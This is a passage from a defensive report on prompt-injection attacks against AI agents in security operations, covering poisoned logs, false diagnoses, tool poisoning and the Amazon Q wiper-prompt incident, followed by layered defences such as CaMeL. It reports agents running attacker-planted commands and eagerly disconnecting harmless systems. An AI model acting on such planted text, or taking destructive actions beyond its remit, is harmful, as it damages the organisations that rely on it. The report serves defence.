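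Disguised commands worked better than obvious ones, as did false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. GPT-4o resisted one open override in all five trials but ran a command attributed to an invented company procedure in all five. Before running such a command, Devstral wrote that the logs documented the solution. A debugging agent is supposed to look for solutions in its evidence, so a planted solution is hard to distinguish from a real one.

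Opus and Sonnet sometimes ran dangerous commands even when they recognised the attack. Opus identified the injection in 80% of trials and Sonnet in 72%. Sonnet never ran the planted command, but it ran other risky ones while investigating the problem or trying to repair it.

Shah also ran the logs through commercial and open-source prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, the most obvious one. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open classifier from ProtectAI caught one but also flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect tool results, so this test couldn't measure its detection rate.

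According to Shah, all the filters recognised the same attacks when the surrounding log format was removed. The timestamps, service names and error messages apparently made the planted commands look like normal maintenance notes. A SOC that tests a filter on isolated attack phrases may therefore get a very misleading result. Shah reported the Model Armor failures to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover ways around its AI safety filters.

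### Hijacking and eagerness

An agent can run a dangerous command because an attacker has misled it or because it acts too readily. Llama's 44% on the controls shows how much the second cause can matter. Some controls were reports that listed the steps already taken to resolve an incident. An agent that repeats those steps can damage a system without any attacker.

Opus ran dangerous commands slightly less often on the attacks (15.6%) than on the controls (18%), so its overall rate is poor evidence of hijacking. Its exact matches with the attacker's chosen commands are better evidence. Sonnet ran nothing dangerous on the controls but did so in 31 attack trials, which suggests that the planted text had an effect even though Sonnet never copied it. However, the attack logs described different faults from the controls, and some of those faults may have prompted riskier repairs.

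The trials in which Llama was told not to fix anything best separate the effect of the attack from the model's own tendency to run dangerous commands. Llama ran no dangerous commands in 50 control trials, so the instruction was enough to stop that tendency. It still ran the attacker's exact command in 48 of 160 attack trials.

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, examined eagerness with tools closer to those of a SOC. The agents could search logs, read emails and alerts, disconnect a machine, block a domain and reset an account. In each simulated incident, an attacker moved from a phishing email to stolen passwords, other machines and finally data theft, while the agent had 15 steps to investigate and respond. Four models each went through 40 incidents:

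| Model | Incidents with a response | Incidents with a wrong response | Share of responses that included a wrong one | Average step of first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

A response here means disconnecting a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. The fourth column is the third divided by the second. These ratios suggest that Sonnet made fewer mistakes mainly because it responded in fewer incidents. When it did respond, it was about as likely as DeepSeek or Gemini to include a wrong target. The scoring didn't penalise an agent for letting the attack continue, so acting less often isn't necessarily better.

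All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often disrupted something harmless as well. Correct actions outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one, but stopping a real threat doesn't make up for disconnecting a system the organization needs. The agents checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their actions.

Every incident also contained injected text. The most effective kind fitted its instructions to the situation and succeeded in 15–25% of cases, compared with 0–7% for obvious overrides. Barnes counted an injection as successful when the agent made a tool call using a name or address that appeared only in the injected text. This could include an agent that merely searched the logs for a suspicious domain, so the true hijacking rate may be lower. Wrong responses were much more common than successful injections, which suggests that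 eagerness caused most of the wrong responses. Testing incidents without injected text would have made this clearer.

### A false diagnosis that leads to a harmful repair

An attacker can lead an agent to choose a harmful repair by planting a believable explanation of a fault, without planting a command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues automated this attack against agents that keep websites and other services running. The attacker starts with no access and no knowledge of the agent.

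The attacker first maps the pages and forms that any visitor can use, then sends faulty requests, such as an attempt to follow a user who doesn't exist, with the false explanation in place of the username. The application logs the username with the error. In the tests, more than 100 errors in a minute raised an alert and started the agent, so the attacker could also choose when the agent would read the planted text.

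The planted text blames the errors on a plausible cause, such as an incompatible software version, and then proposes a repair. In the study, the repair would install software from an attacker's source, downgrade a program to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. After any of these, the attacker could break in by ordinary means.

The researchers tested two agent designs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on three applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. The agents produced the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because it recorded only the web addresses of requests, and encoding those addresses distorted the attacker's text.

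Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no errors. A match doesn't mean the repair took effect, since some organisations have a person carry out repairs. Both tested models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are well behind current ones, although the improvement from the first to the second was modest.

The same study also tested ordinary prompt injection by combining the harmful repair with ten standard phrases that try to replace the model's instructions. None worked on the social network, the easiest target, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. Unlike these phrases, the false diagnosis didn't conflict with the agent's instructions to find a cause and fix it.

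The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to its report. An engineer reviewing the report would see a correct internal detail beside the false cause. Human approval may stop fewer of these attacks than expected, especially if the reviewer sees only the agent's explanation.

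Pasquini and colleagues stopped every attack in their tests by replacing text from visitors with neutral labels before the agent read it. This suits fault repair, which rarely depends on what a visitor typed. A security operations center may need that text as evidence, so it can't use the method as broadly.

### Actuator hijacking in a SOC

Nguyen calls the corresponding attack on a SOC "actuator hijacking". An actuator is the part of a system that carries out a decision, here the software that changes firewall settings or disconnects a machine. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity that a monitored computer logs. Possible harms include hiding an attack, blocking a legitimate service, spreading one action to many machines, corrupting incident records and mixing information from separate cases.

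Nguyen tested a working detection system in which the model's decisions went straight to the firewall. Without defences, attackers' text led the system to take a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, it blocked the gateway that connects its own network to the outside, cutting the network off.

The defence required every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted log field that software had extracted, so the model couldn't take an address from free text and pass it to the firewall. None of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action with the full defence in place. With so few trials, this is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 37%, and Nguyen describes the work as a case study of one model in one installation. Nguyen also withholds the details of the attacks, which makes them harder to misuse but harder to check.

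The rule's effectiveness depends on which fields the team trusts. In the shop example, the rule would prevent the block if the team trusted only the address the server itself recorded. If the team also trusted the header, the payment company's address would pass the check.

### Poisoned tools and connectors

An attacker can also reach an agent through the suppliers of its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services. A program called an MCP server supplies the tool descriptions that go into the agent's prompt.

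In tool poisoning, the server's owner, or someone who has compromised the server, puts instructions in a tool's description. For example, the description of a tool that looks up suspicious addresses might include an instruction to send the full incident record with every request. The server would then receive confidential data during what looks to the analyst like a normal lookup. The description can influence the model even if the model never calls that tool, because the text is in the prompt from the start. If the agent also has a tool that changes the firewall, the attacker could use the same description to try to misuse that tool too.

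Reviewing a connector once may not be enough, because its owner can change the description later. Even if the description stays the same, the server can return false results, such as a clean verdict for the attacker's address. Shah cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who tested tool poisoning against AI coding assistants. Shah also cites *Log-To-Leak*, which made agents send out data through a logging tool instead of planting text in a log.

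The Amazon Q Developer incident of July 2025 shows how a malicious instruction can reach customers through an official update. The affected product was an extension that adds Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the extension's build system had excessive permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

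The planted prompt told the assistant that its goal was to clean the system. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt instructed the assistant to delete local files, cloud storage, virtual servers and user accounts. If the attack had worked, the assistant could have used whatever access the developer had given it, and the cloud service would have received valid requests from a known customer.

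A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and AWS says the code changed no customer systems. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the person claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had submitted their first change on 13 July, four days before the malicious version was released. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure covers all versions and doesn't show how many received the malicious one.

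A separate problem affected the assistant's approval step. AWS acknowledges in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that the tools could run commands such as `find` and `grep` without asking the user. `find` can delete files and start other programs, although developers often regard `find` and `grep` as harmless search commands. A list of commands that need no approval is therefore safe only if it restricts their options. An attack required an open chat session and a user who deliberately had the assistant read a malicious file.

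### Incidents reported in 2026

Reports from 2026 describe attacks on AI tools and a flaw that attackers could use, but they don't confirm that anyone hijacked a SOC's own agent. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, says attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations to produce commands that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. It also says attackers used malicious AI servers that impersonated trusted services to intercept data. CrowdStrike's summary doesn't identify any of the targeted tools as security agents.

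A news article based on that report has the headline *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, which goes further than CrowdStrike's wording. The article says that attackers hadn't yet exploited SOC agents with control over firewalls "in production at scale", which doesn't rule out isolated cases.

A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source general assistant rather than a SOC product, allowed an attack similar to the log attacks in the experiments. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* explains that anyone who could reach the assistant's connection point could write long, unfiltered text into its logs without signing in. If the assistant later read those logs to diagnose a problem, the text could influence its advice or actions. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, released in February. PointGuard, which sells protection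 for AI systems, reports no attacks that used it.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. After a hijacking, the firewall's records would show an authorised change by the SOC's agent, and the team might easily blame any resulting outage on a mistake by the model. To find the real cause, investigators would need the exact text the agent had read before it acted, which the SOC may not have kept.

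## Designing a pipeline that limits the damage

Anyone who can send a web request to a company can put text in front of its SOC's model. A safe design therefore has to assume that malicious text will reach the model and sometimes mislead it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This limits what a misled model can do without depending on the model to recognise the attack.

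### Why recognising attacks isn't enough

Published defences do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules). Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers used automated search and a competition with more than 500 people to fit their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how the model responded. A stranger who writes into a company's logs normally gets no such feedback, but may be able to practise on a copy of the same product.

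Detectors are a common first line of defence. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, built a small model that checks each retrieved text before the main model receives it. It reads the text together with the user's question, because a sentence such as "Delete all previous output" may be normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article. Rai compared it with four detectors that read only the text:

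| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Both uses of a sentence judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for typical phrases | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

For the last column, Rai placed each of 120 sentences in one harmless text and one attack. The same language model generated the training and test texts, which favours Rai's detector. Results can vary greatly with the type of text. In Shah's tests on cloud logs, a ProtectAI classifier caught one of 32 attacks.

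Even a false-alarm rate of 2.6% is high when attacks are rare. If a SOC's assistant retrieves 10,000 texts a day and five contain injections, the detector will raise about 260 false alarms. The real number may well be higher, because threat reports, training material and old tickets often quote attacks. Splunk's *MCP Prompt Injection*, an off-by-default rule that searches an agent's tool traffic for typical injection phrases, lists such quotations among its known false positives.

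False alarms also make an agent less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks adapted to the system still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

A detector trained on injected instructions may be useless against false facts. Rai's detector caught only 2 of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG because they contain false answers and no commands. It also takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request, which is acceptable for an analyst's question but adds up over thousands of alerts. A SOC can still use a detector as a source of alerts if the software keeps the flagged text as evidence.

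### Seven ways to limit the damage

The remaining defences apply at different points in the pipeline:

| Defence | What it mainly stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the origin of every field and document | Outside text that poses as a trusted record | False claims from trusted sources | Keeping labels intact through every step |
| Separate reading from choosing actions | Injected instructions that add new actions | False values and wrong verdicts | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
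| Track information flow | Untrusted values in sensitive actions, and some data leaks | Misleading text that a person reads | Blocked legitimate tasks |
| Check permissions at retrieval | Access to restricted documents | Stolen accounts and wrong access labels | Maintaining accurate labels |
| Limit tools | Attacker's code and large-scale damage | Misuse of the permitted tools | Less automation |
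| Check actions with ordinary code | Forbidden targets and skipped steps | Harmful actions that satisfy the rules | Writing and updating rules |
| Require approval | Mistakes a reviewer can recognise | Mistakes with a convincing explanation | Delay and fatigue |

None of these stops a misled model from describing an attack as harmless. A SOC therefore needs rules for closing alerts as well as for blocking addresses.

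### Keeping track of who wrote what

A log record mixes trusted and untrusted data. The server records the sender's address, while the visitor supplies the user agent. A model can confuse the two kinds of data even if it ignores every instruction in the log.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts text in an untrusted field and imitates the punctuation between fields, so that part of the text looks like a separate record with a trusted sender. Ordinary software reads such text correctly as one field, but the models tested often didn't. Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the attack succeeded in 31–43% of tests with JSON records. In a SOC, an attacker might enter a username that imitates a second log entry in which an administrator approves the login.

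Adding a random suffix to the real field names and instructing the model to trust only names with the correct suffix cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less. Accuracy on harmless records dropped by at most about 7 percentage points. Removing quotation marks and brackets from untrusted fields worked about as well against the attack, but accuracy fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. This would be an especially poor choice for a SOC, because those characters may be part of the evidence of an attack.

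A sturdier design also stores each field's origin outside the text, where ordinary code can check it. Labels such as "server", "visitor", "vendor" and "analyst" would then stay attached when the software copies a log line into a ticket or splits a report into chunks. A vendor's advisory can still be wrong even if it is correctly labeled.

### Separating the reader from the planner

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions:

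- An action selector picks from a list of prepared actions and never receives their results.
- A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no. A hostile document can then corrupt only its own answer.
- In the dual-model design, a privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The planner handles the reader's answers only as named placeholders.
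- In code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program that can call tools and quarantined models.
- Context minimisation removes text the model no longer needs, such as a user's question after the software has turned it into a database query.

A SOC could use map-reduce to search 400 threat reports for mentions of a product, with a separate model reading each one. A threat hunt is harder to fit into these designs because the next query often depends on the last result. In the hunt for the stolen service account, the agent found the correct account name only after looking at sample rows. A planner that never receives results would have to anticipate this problem or leave it to a person.

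CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, combines a privileged model and a quarantined model with labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
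3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

The labels follow the data through the program, a technique called information-flow control. Nikolaou and colleagues rank origins from most to least trusted and give a derived value the rank of its least trusted input. With higher numbers for less trusted origins, a value *z* made from *x* and *y* has

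origin(z) = max(origin(x), origin(y))

An IP address that the reader extracts from a user agent therefore stays untrusted, even if the program copies it into a variable called `attacker_ip`. A policy can stop the firewall tool from accepting it. The labels that list who may read the data can stop the program from sending a confidential report to an outside address.

CaMeL takes some work to set up. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planner needs the format of every tool's results in advance, because it writes the code that processes them before any results exist. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job, but it may be larger in a SOC, since even the fictional company in ExCyTIn-Bench had 57 tables of logs.

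### What the separation achieves and what it costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) retested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools and encounter planted injections. The researchers ran 16 tasks, each combined with nine attacks, on GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5:

| CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
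| Off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| On | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

Separating the reader from the planner stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. About two-thirds of the combinations needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The policies stopped the rest, but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. More than a quarter of the attack runs also didn't finish.

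The low success rate with policies off also depends on the type of attack. Choi and colleagues found that, against leading agent defences, injected instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time, while data posing as a trusted record succeeded up to 50% of the time. The quarantined reader can still return a false value, which the planner then uses in a legitimate step. They conclude that tracking information flow can stop this if the policies are detailed enough, but that such policies are hard to write.

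A second test also found a large loss in usefulness. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. Of the 48 failures, 22 happened because the model's plan was wrong, so a better planner would recover some of the loss.

Designers can recover usefulness by endorsing some untrusted values, which means deliberately treating them as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent called RANDORI, whose planner decides which values to endorse before it receives any outside data. If the reader must choose from *n* fixed options, an attacker who controls the answer can convey at most log₂ *n* bits of information. Four options allow two bits, which is too few to encode an address or a command.

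RANDORI completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had changed the file. Because the agent was doing what the user asked, a policy based on labels alone couldn't have blocked the attack without also blocking the legitimate task. A SOC would face the same problem if an analyst told an agent to apply whatever fix an advisory recommends.

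Endorsement is also riskier in alert triage than in banking. A single bit is enough to change "malicious" to "benign", so restricting the output to a short list of labels gives little protection if the label can close the alert.

### Permissions and tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than the person using it. Document search therefore has to check that person's permissions before it passes any document to a model. An agent started by an alert has no user, so it needs its own account with narrow permissions. For example, an agent that triages web attacks doesn't need access to reports on employee misconduct.

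Tools should be narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of replacing `find`, which can run other programs, with a tool that can only search for files. Restricting network access also helps, but any permitted route out can still carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent allowed to send email could leak data in a plausible message. A SOC can reduce this risk by limiting recipients to its own staff and checking the data's labels before sending.

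### Checking a plan before it runs

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with a program that checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It turns the plan into a map of every possible path and tests each one against formal rules. Two of their rules for a SOC, slightly simplified, are:

AG(block_ip → not ip_tainted)

AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve or escalate))

AG means "at every step on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The first rule forbids the agent to block an address from an untrusted source. The second requires it to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path to the planner, which can revise the plan.

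The checker rejected all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote by hand, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what the extra check can do but not how often it would help. The checker can also reject a safe plan, because it simplifies loops and treats any data of uncertain origin as untrusted.

Two of the rules show how hard it is to write good ones. The rule for human approval requires only that the plan has requested approval. In the example plan, the agent isolates the computer in the next step without checking the answer, so the approval tool would have to stop the plan after a refusal. The other rule requires the plan to isolate the computer on every path. This catches an agent that skips the response to a real attack, but it would also reject any plan that lets the agent close a false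 alarm.

### Approval that helps

Human approval works poorly if the reviewer sees only the agent's account. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all of which asked the user before running a command. In explaining their requests, the agents repeated the attacker's false evidence, such as a claim that a project's maintainer had recommended the command. The researchers expect users to be fooled, although they didn't measure how often.

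A better approval screen would show the original evidence, who wrote each part and what the action will affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Asking them to approve every log search would tire them for little benefit, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that could cause real harm.

### One malicious log entry, step by step

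Suppose the attacker from the online-shop example sends another request containing a database command. The request comes from 203.0.113.7, but the attacker puts the payment company's address, 198.51.100.20, in a header. The attacker also writes in the user agent field that the SOC approved the request as a test. The attacker hopes the SOC will either ignore the request or block the payment company.

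In this invented design, the planner has written the following program for alerts of this type:

```
record  = get_record(alert)
reading = reader(record.visitor_text)
test    = find_approved_test(record.server_ip, record.time)
ticket  = open_ticket(record, reading, test)
if test:
    close(ticket)
else:
    if approved(ticket, record.server_ip):
        block(record.server_ip)
    escalate(ticket)
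```

The entry passes through the defences as follows:

1. The parser labels the time and 203.0.113.7 as written by the server. It labels the database command, the header and the user agent as written by the visitor.
2. The injection detector finds no command addressed to a model and lets the text through.
3. The planner receives only the type of alert, so the visitor's text can't add a step to the program.
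4. The quarantined reader believes the text. It reports an approved test and names the payment company as the source. It has no tools and no access to other documents, so it can't run anything or look up secrets.
5. The software puts the reader's answer in the ticket and labels it untrusted. If the program had tried to block the address the reader named, the policy would have refused.
6. Ordinary code searches the SOC's register of approved tests, which visitors can't edit. It finds no test from 203.0.113.7, so the ticket stays open.
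7. The analyst sees the database command and the server's address beside the reader's mistaken summary, and approves a block on 203.0.113.7.
8. The blocking tool adds one address for 24 hours. It would have refused any address on a list of essential partners.

The attack has still put a false summary in a ticket and taken some of an analyst's time. A less careful analyst might believe the summary and reject the block. If the ticket later enters the knowledge base without its labels, the false claim could mislead the model again.

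This program also sends a person every alert that has no approved test, which a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day couldn't handle. The team could add rules that close alerts using trusted fields alone, for example when the firewall blocked a request and the same address made no later connection. If such rules closed 80% of the alerts, people would still have 2,000 to read each day, or about 42 shifts' work. The team could use the reader's verdicts to sort those 2,000 by urgency, but an attacker who fooled the reader would then send their own alert to the back of the queue.

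### Testing and logging the assistant

To investigate a hijacked agent, a team needs a record of what the model read and did. The software should save the full text of each prompt with its origin labels, the model's version, the plan, every tool call and the name of anyone who approved an action. Refused calls are especially useful because one, such as an attempt to block the payment company, may be the first sign of an injection. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records, and the team should restrict access to them because they may contain secrets. They also contain attackers' text, so copying them into the knowledge base would give attackers another way to poison it.

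Tests should place attacks inside realistic log records, as Shah's results suggest. They should also include harmless reports that quote attacks, so the team can learn how many false alarms to expect. The testers then need time to adapt their attacks to the defences.

A perfect score on a small test can be misleading. RANDORI stopped every attack in the 47 harder combinations with two of its three models, but *The LLMbda Calculus* calculates that this result is consistent with a true resistance as low as 92.4%.

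Public benchmarks also leave out attacks that begin in one session and take effect in another, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. A single author classified the survey's 116 papers, which makes this finding less certain. A SOC can create its own test by planting a false claim in a closed practice ticket and asking the assistant about a similar case weeks later. The survey also argues that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. Each entry point therefore needs its own test, and the team should repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change.

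### Official guidance

NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, all treat prompt injection as having no complete fix. In its 2025 report on attacks against AI, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. One of its examples is using several models with different permissions.

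OWASP puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It recommends filters, fixed output formats, minimal permissions, human approval for high-risk actions and regular attack tests. Results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that filters deserve less confidence than limits on permissions.

The NCSC is the most pessimistic. In a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, it warns that comparing the two can mislead, because database software can keep commands and data apart and language models can't. The NCSC therefore concentrates on limiting the consequences, and advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

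### Whether such agents should act alone

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a narrow agent can resist injection even if its model remains vulnerable, but they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models. CaMeL's results support the first claim for injected instructions. No attack succeeded in the 588 completed runs with its security policies enabled, and the protection came from ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it processes.

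The argument against letting agents act alone is that many harmful decisions don't require an injected instruction. An agent that resists every injected command could still close an alert because of a false report. Giving an agent more discretion also seems to increase the risk. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, but 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the request.

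Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve this, since some analysts in Bono's trial accepted false verdicts. Human review helps most when the reviewer can check evidence that the attacker couldn't write.

The case for letting the model act without approval is strongest when trusted fields determine the target and the team can easily reverse the action. Ending a suspicious login session usually meets both conditions. Closing an alert because of something a visitor wrote meets neither, since the text is untrusted and the team may never look at the alert again. Disconnecting a directory server can stop the whole company from working, so it should need approval even when the evidence is good.

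Waiting for approval can also do harm. If ransomware is spreading at night, an hour's delay may do far more damage than wrongly disconnecting a few laptops. A team could let the agent disconnect up to five laptops an hour on its own and require approval for any server. An attacker who fooled the agent could then keep five people from working for an hour, a risk the company may reasonably accept.
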